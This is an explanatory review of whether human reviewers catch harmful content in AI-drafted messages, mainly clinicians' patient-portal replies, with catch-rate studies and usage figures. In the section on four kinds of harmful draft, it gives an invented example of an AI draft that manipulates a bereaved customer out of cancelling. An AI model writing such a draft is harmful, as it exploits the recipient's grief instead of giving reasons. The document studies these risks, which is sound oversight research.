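# Human review of AI-drafted messages before they are sent: does it stop harmful or manipulative content?

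## What is pre-send review, and what would it mean for it to work?

In pre-send review, a language model (software that generates text from a written prompt) drafts a message and a person, the reviewer, reads it before it is sent. The reviewer can send the draft unchanged, edit it, replace it or discard it. Often the reviewer is also the person named as the sender. Organisations use this arrangement partly to save effort and partly because they expect the reviewer to stop drafts that are wrong, inappropriate or manipulative.

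Most of the research comes from health care, where patients write to their clinicians through secure websites called portals. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reported that the number of patient messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum et al., 2025) cites figures of up to 20 messages and 50 minutes a day per clinician, with 37% of that time outside working hours. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, has built AI drafting into its software. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo et al., 2025) found 23 studies of such drafts. All seven studies in live clinics used Epic's software with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

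Customer-service staff also edit suggested answers, and volunteers on peer-support platforms can use drafts when they write to people in distress. Email assistants draft private correspondence for their users to review. OpenAI describes one example, the Instant Reply feature in the email program Superhuman. AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, can write an email along the way and pause for approval before sending it. In *Should AI workflows advance without human approval?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one participant valued such pauses as a chance to catch a bad intermediate result before later steps build on it. These reviewers differ in what they know. A physician has the patient's chart, whereas someone approving an agent's email may not have followed the steps that led to it.

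### One message, from prompt to delivery

At the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, software sorts each patient message into one of four categories: general questions, results, medications or paperwork. It then builds a prompt for the model that drafts the reply, using the instructions for that category, the patient's message and chart data such as age, allergies, medications and future appointments. *Prompt engineering with a large language model to assist providers* (Afshar, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar prompt at UW Health in Wisconsin, which also included the most recent clinical note. Clinicians in Groningen could not see the instructions, so they judged each draft without knowing what the hospital had asked the model to do.

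*AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) reports that drafts at UC San Diego Health typically took less than a minute to appear. If none appeared within four minutes, the physician saw the patient's message alone. Otherwise the physician saw the message and draft together, with two buttons, "Start with Draft" and "Start Blank Reply". The Groningen software did not let clinicians send a draft directly from this preview; they had to open it as a reply first. Among the San Diego physicians who got the tool first, the median time from selecting a message to starting a reply was 31 seconds, and sending took roughly another minute. Those times cover all their replies, including ones they wrote from scratch.

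The elbow patient is a real case, and Tai-Seale and colleagues print both the AI draft and the physician's edited reply. The draft said that an x-ray or a referral for physical therapy might be necessary. The physician kept only the first sentence, about the knee, and told the patient that x-rays were unlikely to show much without an acute injury and that an examination should come first. The edits cut the reply from 103 words to 59.

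The message went out with a line stating that part of it "was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by" the physician. The software added that line to the bottom of the draft by default, before any physician had edited it. UW Health instead notified patients that AI might help with drafts but did not label individual messages.

Researchers usually assess what a reviewer did by comparing the draft with the message sent. One measure is edit distance, the number of character changes needed to turn the first into the second. Afshar and colleagues used a version that counts insertions, deletions, substitutions and swaps of neighbouring characters. They converted it to a similarity scale on which 1 means identical, and classed anything below about 0.67 as "different". Edit distance measures how much a reviewer changed, which is only loosely related to whether the change mattered.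 In an example from Groningen, the draft advised a patient recovering from norovirus to wait until three weeks had passed before sending in a stool sample, and the clinician changed this to four weeks. That correction adds far less to the edit distance than the good wishes the clinician also added.

### Where the requirement came from

Calls for a human reader predate these hospital systems. In 2020 OpenAI let outside developers build its GPT-3 models into their own products. Its launch post, as updated that September, listed "systems design that keeps a human in the loop" among the constraints that make text generation safer, alongside content filters and limits on length. OpenAI also reviewed each application before launch. *Understanding use case guidelines* (Tingiris, 2021) quotes the definition of safety that OpenAI published for developers, which went well beyond factual error to cover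 "physical, psychological, or social harm".

OpenAI accepted human review as one of several safeguards. According to its article *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021), developers had to build in protections before launch, such as a human in the loop, rate limits and user verification. For some uses, though, human review seems to have determined whether OpenAI gave permission. In *Discrepency on Usage Guidelines*, another forum thread, a developer asked why OpenAI permitted article writing but not video scripts. A reply on the company's behalf allowed assistive script writing "with a human-in-the-loop". The rule was firmer for people who posted GPT-3's output under their own names. OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy* included the instruction "Manually review each generation before sharing", and for published works it assigned ultimate responsibility to a human.

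AI21, a rival developer, based its review requirement on audience size. Its *Responsible use* guidelines prohibited automatically posting generated text where more than 100 people might see it, so a Twitter bot was acceptable only if a human checked each tweet. A customer-service bot that talked to people one at a time needed no reviewer. This rule makes sense for limiting the spread of misinformation in public, but it is less suited to preventing manipulation, which can target one person in a private conversation.

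OpenAI later loosened its controls. According to the change log in its *Usage policies*, developers no longer had to wait for approval from October 2022, and two weeks later they no longer had to register their applications. In its business terms, OpenAI (2023) made customers responsible for evaluating output, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". *Safety best practices* still recommends that a human review outputs "wherever possible". It also states a condition that the early documents left implicit, that the reviewer should know the system's limitations and have whatever is necessary to verify the output, such as the original notes behind a summary. For at least one use, OpenAI no longer accepts review as a remedy. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibit individually tailored campaign messages even when a human checks them first.

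### Four kinds of harmful draft

A harmful draft is one that would cause harm if the reviewer sent it unchanged. It can be harmful in four ways, and each requires something different from the reviewer.

The simplest case is a false statement. Help Scout's *GPT-3 and AI in Customer Support* compares GPT-3's answers with those of the company's staff. When a customer could not open an account, GPT-3's answer was that it could see no issues with the account creation. A staff member looked up the attempt and found that the company's filters had blocked it. A reviewer could have caught the error, but only by leaving the draft to look up the attempt.

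A dangerous omission is harder to see because nothing in the draft marks it. Another San Diego patient had been tolerating a medicine well and mentioned that the pharmacy had a 1.75 mg dose. The draft offered a prescription for that dose and suggested an appointment to discuss it. The physician instead warned the patient right away that the dose was fairly high, carried a risk of side effects and, according to the pharmacy, could not be split. Sending the draft might have done no harm, since it suggested an appointment, but the physician had to supply the missing warning from their own knowledge.

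A message has an inappropriate tone if it is cold, presumptuous or badly matched to the recipient's state. According to Hu and colleagues, Baxter and colleagues (2024) found that drafted replies to patients' negative messages were useful starting points but could escalate emotional conversations. Too much warmth can also put people off, and some of the San Diego physicians disliked what they called an "overly nice" tone.

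Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or exploiting their weaknesses rather than by giving them reasons. OpenAI prohibits using its services for manipulation, which it describes in similar terms. In an invented example, a customer asks to cancel a subscription, and the draft reply gently mentions her recent bereavement and how lonely other members felt after leaving. Every sentence might be true, the cancellation instructions complete and the tone kind, so a reviewer who checked only for errors, gaps and rudeness would pass it. A draft can also be both false and manipulative, for example if it invents a deadline to hurry the recipient.

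Research has concentrated on the first three. The outcomes that Hu and colleagues catalogue include accuracy, completeness, empathy, tone and usefulness. The ratings of potential harm considered incorrect content and unfriendly or biased communication. Neither list includes manipulation. Some of the measures could even favor manipulative drafts, because a draft that uses warmth to steer its reader may score well on empathy.

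### The basic sum

Whether review works depends on three quantities. The base rate, *p*, is the share of all drafts that are harmful before review. The catch rate, *c*, is the share of those harmful drafts that the reviewer fixes or stops. The third, *a*, is easy to forget: it is the share of sound drafts that editing makes harmful, for instance when a hurried physician shortens a reply and cuts out a warning. Harmful messages therefore come from two places, the harmful drafts that slip through and the sound drafts that the reviewer spoils:

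harmful share of sent messages = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

Suppose, with numbers invented purely for illustration, that a model writes 1,000 drafts, that *p* is 10%, *c* is 70% and *a* is 1%.

| Invented example | Drafts | Harmful when sent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before review | 100 | 30 |
| Sound before review | 900 | 9 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 |

Review cuts the share of harmful messages from 10% to 3.9%. This calculation assumes that every draft leads to one sent message, which is reasonable for a patient portal, where a physician who discards a draft normally writes a reply instead. If the reviewer blocked the 70 harmful drafts and sent nothing in their place, the share would be 39 out of 930, or about 4.2%.

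A single catch rate can also hide which harms a reviewer misses. If 90 of the 100 harmful drafts contain clinical errors and the other 10 are manipulative, a reviewer who catches 70 of the errors and none of the manipulation still has a catch rate of 70%. A high catch rate for factual errors is therefore no evidence about how well reviewers catch manipulation, and the rate has to be calculated separately for each kind of harm. The catch rate also ignores severity, so a clumsy greeting counts as much as a fatal dose.

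Several weaknesses of human checking affect these quantities. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it independently, and it lowers *c*. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military, which attributed the bias to limited attention and found it especially pronounced under heavy mental load. Anchoring is the influence of a text someone has already seen on what they then write or judge. It may persist through heavy editing, since a reviewer can replace every sentence of a draft and keep its plan. A rubber stamp is approval that the reviewer would have given whatever the draft said, so *c* and *a* are both zero and the harmful share stays at *p*. An unedited message alone does not prove that the approval was a rubber stamp, because a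 careful reviewer will also leave a good draft unchanged.

### Compared with what?

Whether review "reduces harm" depends on what it is compared with. One alternative is to send the same drafts unreviewed. Compared with that, review reduces harm when it removes more harm than it adds, that is, when *pc* is greater than (1 − *p*)*a*. With the invented values for *c* and *a*, this is true when more than about 1.4% of drafts are harmful.

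A hospital deciding whether to buy the software has a different comparison to make, between reviewed drafts and the messages its clinicians would write without it. If clinicians writing alone would have sent 30 harmful messages in 1,000, the 39 in the example are worse, even though the reviewers caught most of the bad drafts. The San Diego project's design suited this comparison. It randomly assigned 52 volunteer physicians to start using drafts immediately or three weeks later, and followed 70 colleagues who had none. But its main outcomes were time, reply length and willingness to recommend the tool. Access to drafts was associated with 21.8% more reading time and 17.9% longer replies, neither of which shows whether the replies were safer.

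Two simulated studies come closer, though both concern clinical content. Hu and colleagues describe one by Tailor and colleagues (2024) in which retina specialists rated answers to 21 patient questions. Answers by an expert working with GPT-4 scored highest overall for information quality, ahead of those by experts alone or models alone. In the other, by Chen and colleagues (2024), about 7% of GPT-4's drafts for 100 hypothetical cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death, which gives a rough base rate for a demanding specialty and a model of that period.

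The remaining alternative is an automated check, or classifier, that labels outputs as acceptable or not. In 2021 OpenAI had one that sorted text into safe, sensitive and unsafe, and set it to err on the side of caution, which meant more false alarms. It now offers developers a free moderation service. An organisation can use both a classifier and a reviewer, but it then has to measure the reviewer's contribution on the drafts that remain. Suppose a classifier blocks 90 of the 100 harmful drafts in the invented example and none of the sound ones. The reviewer now reads 910 drafts, catches seven of the ten harmful ones and, at the same rate as before, makes nine of the 900 sound ones harmful. Twelve harmful messages go out, compared with ten using the classifier alone. A reviewer who edited only when something was clearly wrong would spoil fewer sound drafts, and could still let through fewer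 harmful messages than the classifier alone.

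## How many harmful drafts do reviewers catch?

The 70% catch rate in the invented example was a guess. Measured rates run from about a third to more than four fifths, and the lowest comes from the study that most closely resembles pre-send review. Measuring a catch rate requires someone other than the reviewer to know which drafts are harmful. Some researchers write errors into drafts and see whether reviewers remove them. Others ask independent experts which outputs from a model's ordinary use were harmful and what the reviewer did with them. The studies that yield a catch rate all deal with clinical or transcription errors. None included manipulative drafts, so a reviewer's catch rate for manipulation could be higher or lower than any of these figures.

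### Planted errors in patient messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test, in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-generated draft reply that they could edit before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained an error.

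Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled the name of a medication, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered generic advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The first two errors are false statements, which a physician could correct in the draft. The other two are mainly dangerous omissions. Those drafts could read well, since the warning signs were in the patient's message.

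Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error. Only five dealt with the ketoacidosis, and only one fixed all four drafts. On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the flawed drafts, so they caught about one third. That estimate is based on 80 decisions (20 physicians with four drafts each). Treating the decisions as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 24% to 45%, but the true uncertainty is wider because the same 20 people reviewed the same four errors. A different choice of errors could have changed the result considerably.

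Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Another four to eight edited the draft but left the error in place. An edited message is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer found the error.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were helpful, 90% that they were trustworthy and 80% that they reduced cognitive workload. Fewer thought the drafts were empathetic (75%), safe to use (75%) or accurate (70%). Yet 19 of the 20 physicians had just sent at least one reply with an error in it. Satisfaction surveys are common in evaluations of drafting tools, but these results suggest they are a poor substitute for counting errors.

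Biro and colleagues suggest that the sound drafts, 14 of the 18, may have made the physicians less attentive, because people become more complacent as a system becomes more reliable. Medical Economics also lists confirmation bias, fatigue and a tendency to stop looking for other diagnoses once the draft has supplied a plausible one. The experiment could not separate these explanations, because every physician saw the same mixture of drafts. It also had no group of physicians who answered the messages from scratch, and some of them might have missed the ketoacidosis even without a draft. The study therefore measures how often review failed, but not how much of the failure the drafts caused.

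### Are omissions harder to catch?

*From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted legal drafting, points out that a lawyer can check a fabricated citation against a database, but nothing in a brief shows that it has left out a controlling precedent. The lawyer can find the gap only by redoing the research. On this view, reading the output cannot be an adequate check for omissions, however careful the reader is.

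The physicians' results do not fit this pattern neatly. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, note that the physicians in Biro's study caught omissions at roughly the same rate as objective errors. One reason may be that a patient's message shows some of what the reply should cover. Someone who reads about a swollen, painful leg can check whether the reply deals with it, whereas a precedent missing from a legal brief appears nowhere on the lawyer's screen. Portal replies can also omit a relevant fact that neither the patient nor the draft mentions, such as an old test result in the chart. The study included only four errors, so the real rates could still differ by a fairly large amount.

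Fox and colleagues found a much sharper difference when language models did the checking. They built pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one error, and asked the models to score each note against a transcript of the consultation. When the error was an added or altered statement, the eight designs they tested scored the flawed note below the clean version 79% to 94% of the time, with ties counted as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so 50% to 63% of the time, where 50% is chance. Changing the wording of the instructions barely helped. Making the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note helped more, but the better of two such methods detected only 36.9% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. This detection rate is not directly comparable with the physicians' one third, because checking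 clinical notes is a different task from checking patient messages, but it does mean that an organisation cannot assume a classifier will find the omissions its reviewers miss.

### Would the physicians have done better at work?

A planted-error study may overstate how well people review in practice. In Biro's study, 22% of drafts contained errors, which is probably far more than most reviewers see. In the simulated oncology study by Chen and colleagues, about 7% of drafts were judged capable of severe harm. If attention fades as errors become rarer, physicians who see one bad draft in a hundred will catch a smaller share than those who see one in five. People also tend to take more care when they know researchers will read what they send, and a simulation lacks the interruptions of a working clinic.

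The catch rate may also understate real performance, for equally plausible reasons. The patients were fictional, so physicians may have read less carefully than they would if a missed error could hurt someone. A family doctor who has treated a child for years knows things that a simulated message can't include, and can phone the parents if something seems odd. The researchers also chose the errors, which affects the catch rate. A misspelled drug name is an unusual mistake for a language model, and reviewers will catch a smaller share of subtle errors than of the mix a model makes by itself. In practice, someone else, such as a pharmacist, might also query the misspelled drug name, which would prevent the harm without raising the reviewer's catch rate.

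These effects work in opposite directions, and the study gives no way to compare their sizes. The one-third figure is best read as proof that practising physicians can miss serious errors most of the time under fairly ordinary conditions, but it is a much weaker guide to the rate in any particular clinic.

### Harmful advice in live clinics

Evidence from real consultations avoids some of these problems. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, studied a tool in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi between July and September 2024. The staff were mostly clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe independently. When they pressed a button in the medical record, OpenAI's GPT-4o read their notes and suggested diagnoses, tests and treatments. This resembles pre-send review only in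 part, because the model was advising clinicians rather than drafting messages to patients, but the clinicians still had to decide which suggestions to act on.

A panel of trained Kenyan physicians reviewed 1,469 of these encounters and judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). Inappropriate medication was the most common problem, followed by failure to mention a critical alternative diagnosis. Clinicians adopted the harmful advice fully in 25 cases, partly in 42 and not at all in 48. If only complete rejection counts as a catch, they caught 42% (95% confidence interval about 33% to 51%). If partial adoption also counts, the rate rises to 78%, but that seems too generous, since the panel judged that part of the harmful advice had still reached the final record. Follow-up reviews found no patient who had come to harm as a result.

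Even the 42% may overstate how well the clinicians caught harmful advice. In these clinics, ignoring the tool was enough to keep any new suggestion out of the record, so a clinician who never read its output would have "caught" all its harmful advice except where it endorsed something already in the notes. Clinicians made no changes in response to the model in 62% of all encounters, so many of the 48 rejections may have come from people who were generally ignoring the tool and had not noticed anything wrong. In pre-send review, by contrast, a reviewer who approves a harmful draft without reading it sends it.

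Agweyu and colleagues report that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones, which is the study's most worrying comparison. The 22% matches the 118 encounters in which the tool helped reduce a risk, divided by the 547 in which the panel had found a safety concern in the clinician's original notes. Counting only the encounters in which the model clearly offered useful guidance brings the figure closer to 25%, still far below 58%.

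The clinicians did not necessarily prefer bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the cases with major safety concerns, they found that many were judgement calls and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician "adopts" that kind of advice by leaving the notes unchanged, whereas adopting good advice usually means changing something. The panel's ratings were also uneven, and one evaluator contributed 10 of the 37 major concerns. The comparison is still bad news for review, because reviewers are least likely to question advice that repeats their own mistakes.

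The tool also removed risks, and did so more often than it introduced them. It helped in 118 encounters, fully resolving the risk in 67 and partly resolving it in 51. In one consultation, a clinician had diagnosed only a runny nose in a 25-year-old woman. The model flagged that her blood results indicated anaemia, and the clinician added this to the record. Harmful advice reached the final notes in fewer encounters (67), so clinics could reasonably prefer to have the tool even though its users missed more than half of its harmful suggestions. These counts are not conclusive, because they weight minor and major risks equally and the study had no comparison group of encounters without the tool.

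It also contains a rare measurement of something close to *a*, the share of sound drafts that editing makes harmful. In 13 encounters, or 0.9%, clinicians made a change that the model hadn't prompted and that introduced a new risk. The clinicians were changing their own notes, so the figure may not apply to edited messages, but it is close to the 1% in the invented example.

A rate that small starts to matter as models improve. In the invented example, review did more harm than good when fewer than about 1.4% of drafts were harmful. That threshold rises to nearly 5% if reviewers catch only 20% of errors when they see fewer of them. The models in these studies are all at least a generation old, so today's base rates for the same tasks are probably lower. Whether catch rates have also fallen is unknown.

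### Which errors get through?

*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) applied an automated error checker to 1,570 drafts from real patient messaging. Clinicians had used 132 of them and discarded the rest. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, which suggests that clinicians were choosing the better drafts.

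Clinicians discarded 92% of all the drafts, and those drafts contained 96% of all the errors. Discarding 92% of the drafts at random would have removed about 92% of the errors, so most of the apparent success comes from how rarely clinicians used the drafts.

Clinicians seem to have avoided drafts with visible faults, such as an incomplete answer, a lack of empathy, the wrong patient's data or the wrong name in the greeting. Several subtler problems were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failing to tell a patient to seek more urgent care, departing from clinical guidelines and leaving out instructions on what to do if symptoms got worse. The largest difference, 1.1 percentage points, amounts to only one or two drafts out of 132, and the errors were counted before any editing. They were also identified by an automated checker, a kind of tool that Fox and colleagues found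 unreliable on omissions. The pattern is plausible, but confirming it would take a larger sample and human judges.

### The best figures for human review

The most impressive figures in favour of review come from medical dictation. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation tools for dentistry and wider health care, states that human review makes "a meaningful difference", cutting clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That appears to be a catch rate of almost 90%.

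The figures are accurate, but two separate reviews produced them. They come from *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018), which followed 217 notes that physicians had dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software transcribed each recording, a professional medical transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers compared the note at each stage with their own careful transcript of the recording.

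| Stage | Notes with a clinically significant error | Share of the 217 notes |
|---|---|---|
| Speech-recognition text | 138 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 | 14.7% |
| After the physician signed | 17 | 7.8% |

The transcriptionists' review reduced the number of flawed notes from 138 to 32, or by 77%. The physicians' review then reduced it from 32 to 17, or by 47%, though with so few notes the 95% interval runs from about 31% to 64%. These are net figures, because reviewers can also introduce errors. The physicians' task was also harder, since the transcriptionists had already removed the errors that were easiest to find.

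The physician's signature is the closer parallel to pre-send review, and some physicians seem to have barely read what they signed. Where a recording was unintelligible, transcriptionists typically left a conspicuous blank with question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes (7.4%) still contained these marks, and in three of them the missing word was clinically significant. The median time to signature was more than 23 hours, so some physicians were checking the text against a fading memory of what they had said.

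The transcriptionists had advantages that few reviewers of AI drafts share. Checking was their job, and they could compare the text with the recording. Many speech-recognition errors are also easy to spot. The software turned "follow up in 3 to 5 d" into "neck veins are evaluated", and "Camry", the car, into "Academy". Other errors could be as dangerous as a language model's, such as an inserted "no" that denied an obstruction the physician had observed. But a language model's mistakes are generally fluent and fit the surrounding text, so reviewers lack one of the cues the transcriptionists had. The study is good evidence that a trained checker with access to the source can remove most errors, but much weaker evidence that a busy physician's approval will do the same.

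A small experiment in Seoul also produced a high catch rate. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians write discharge notes for 50 past cases, first by hand and then by editing AI drafts. An audit of the drafts found one invention, a record of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians (83%) removed it, and the one who did not was the least experienced. This catch rate rests on a single error, and the physicians had already written up the same patient by hand in a session that ended an hour before the editing began, so they knew the case unusually well.

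| Study | What people were checking | Harmful items | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | Draft replies to patients | 80 decisions on 4 drafts | About 33% |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Advice to clinicians | 115 outputs | 42% |
| Zhou and colleagues, physicians | Their own dictated notes, already corrected once | 32 notes | 47% |
| Zhou and colleagues, transcriptionists | Speech-recognition text | 138 notes | 77% |
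| Song and colleagues | Draft discharge notes | 6 decisions on 1 error | 83% |

These rates count different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The two highest came from reviewers who had a recording of what was said or had recently written up the same case themselves. In the study with the lowest rate, half of the errors required physicians to notice a dangerous condition that the draft had missed. This pattern fits the idea that catching errors depends heavily on having something to compare the draft with. But the studies also differ in the type of error, the reviewers' training and the time available, so they cannot show how much of the difference in rates is due to having such a reference.

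### Is the reviewed text better than either alone?

The final document can be good even if reviewers catch few harmful errors. The draft may be better than what the reviewer would have written, and the reviewer may improve it in other ways. To measure both effects, researchers have to compare reviewed drafts with unedited drafts and with text that people wrote alone.

Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, tested AI-drafted clinical documents in a pilot trial at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. They randomised 21 doctors from the ophthalmology department, and 17 took part. Eight edited AI drafts and nine wrote from scratch. Working from the same six simulated patient records, each doctor produced a discharge summary and a referral letter for every patient. The researchers kept the unedited drafts as a third group.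 The drafting tool used Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small and fast Google model, to pull facts from the record into a template. Ophthalmologists who did not know which group a document came from rated its overall quality from 0 to 10.

| Document | Reviewed draft | Doctor alone | Unedited draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summary | 7.8 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| Referral letter | 8.0 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The reviewed drafts scored highest for both documents. In the main analysis, their advantage over doctors writing alone was statistically significant for referral letters but not for discharge summaries. They also scored better than the doctors' own documents in nearly all of six areas, which included accuracy, hallucinations and potential harm. This is the clearest evidence that review can produce something better than either the person or the model would alone. Editing a draft took about a minute less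 than writing for the summaries and about a minute more for the referrals, but neither difference was statistically significant.

However, the unedited drafts scored about as well on potential harm as the documents doctors wrote alone, although the drafts' overall quality was much lower. Much of what the doctors added may therefore have been polish and completeness. Takayama and colleagues rated the documents but did not count the errors in each draft and its edited version, so there is no way to calculate a catch rate from their scores. Only one specialist rated each case, and two of the raters had helped write the simulated records. The hospital department had also developed the tool with the company that sells it.

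In Song's experiment in Seoul, three independent emergency physicians compared unedited AI drafts of notes, the same drafts after physicians had edited them, and notes that physicians wrote by hand. They rated each version from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The unedited drafts scored highest for completeness (4.34) and correctness (4.45), followed by the edited drafts (4.23 and 4.38) and the notes written by hand (4.03 and 4.20). Editing made the notes more concise, but the physicians may have cut useful details along with the padding. A hurried reviewer might likewise cut a warning from a message to a patient.

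These losses are small and may not be real. The raters saw the same 50 drafts six times each, which could have affected their judgement. When Song and colleagues used only the first rating of each case, editing no longer made a significant difference to completeness or correctness. The raters also agreed least about correctness. Both trials show that people working from drafts can produce better documents than people working alone, but their results differ on whether people improve the drafts. The Seoul trial used a model further trained on the hospital's own discharge notes, while the Kyoto trial used a small general-purpose model to fill in templates. This may explain the difference, because weaker drafts leave reviewers more to improve.

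A much larger body of research on people working with AI shows a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's contribution, as in pre-send review.

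The result depended on whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. In one set of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with an AI, but the AI alone was right 73% of the time. When the same researchers asked people to identify birds, the people scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73%, and together they reached 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the machine. In pre-send review, a person would therefore add most when they have relevant knowledge that the model lacks. One example is the San Diego physician who knew that a tablet could not be split.

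These averages apply only partly to message drafting. About 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options, such as real or fake. Only about 10% came from tasks in which people created something. In those, the combinations did slightly better than the better of the two alone, though the difference could have been due to chance. Pre-send review involves both kinds of task. Editing a draft is creative, but approving it is a choice between two options, and that choice is the part meant to stop harm. The analysis also predates most research on language models, so it is partly out of date.

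The same researchers have since addressed that last problem in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and combine 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. The averages were very similar to the earlier ones. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments test the AI by itself. Performance included speed and creative quality as well as accuracy, and results varied greatly between experiments, so gains like those in Kyoto are possible despite the average loss.

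The first comparison is the relevant one for a hospital whose clinicians would otherwise write every reply themselves, and it favours using AI drafts. The second is more relevant to whether a human check makes a good model's output safer, and it gives no reason to assume that the check helps. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that other features of those experiments could explain this. Pre-send review usually isn't divided this way, since the model writes the whole message and the reviewer is responsible for checking all of it.

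## How much do people edit or discard drafts in everyday use?

Few hospitals have experts grade AI drafts for harm, but drafting software can record whether a clinician used a draft and how much of it they sent. These records come from ordinary work, so they avoid the artificial conditions of a planted-error test, though they don't show which drafts were harmful. The published records cover clinical messages and notes, and none of the researchers looked for manipulation.

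### How often do clinicians start from the draft?

In most American deployments, clinicians ignored the draft most of the time. Garcia, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, followed 162 clinicians at Stanford for five weeks in the summer of 2023. When a draft was available, the average clinician clicked "start with draft" for 20% of their replies. That average counts each clinician equally, however many replies they sent. Across all replies, the figure was about 14%, because clinicians who sent few replies tended to use drafts more often.

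*Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports an even lower figure at the University of Colorado, where staff used 2,596 (12%) of 21,323 drafts between September 2023 and March 2024. That percentage is based on every draft the software produced, which may include drafts for messages that nobody answered in writing. Counting those drafts can lower the percentage substantially. At a New York health system, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (Mandal and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% of messages with a draft received no response. Staff there chose the draft in 19.4% of the cases where they saw one, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

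In Groningen, clinicians started from the draft in 58% of 919 replies sent in the spring of 2024. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues compared each draft with the message sent. By their main measure, only 43% of the replies started from a draft, or about a quarter of all replies, kept a tenth or more of its text. Some clinicians may have clicked on the draft by accident and then deleted it. Others probably kept more than the main measure suggests, because a second measure, of word overlap, put the median at 58% for the replies that had supposedly kept less than a tenth.

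| Study | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia and colleagues | Starting from the draft, averaged across clinicians | 20% |
| English and colleagues | Drafts used, out of all drafts produced | 12% |
| Mandal and colleagues | Choosing the draft when the software showed one | 19.4% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies started from the draft | 58% |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues | Replies that also kept at least a tenth of its text | 25% |

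Use of drafts varied as much within hospitals as between them. Groningen gave every specialty the same prompts, but ear, nose and throat specialists started from the draft in 93% of replies and oncologists in 21%. Stanford's primary care pharmacists used 44% of their drafts, compared with 15% for physicians and advanced practitioners in the same division. English and colleagues suggest that physicians may receive more complex messages, which are harder for the model to answer. A low rate of use can therefore reflect difficult messages as well as cautious reviewers.

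Clinicians who did use drafts generally changed them. Only five of the 43 Colorado clinicians who answered a survey agreed that significant edits were rarely needed. Hu and colleagues report that clinicians at UW Health used 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. Overall use there rose from 17.5% to 35.8% in a later phase, but by then the hospital had added 17 nurses to the original group of physicians, so the change may have come from the new users. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) covered 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and also found low use and a near-universal need for edits in live deployments.

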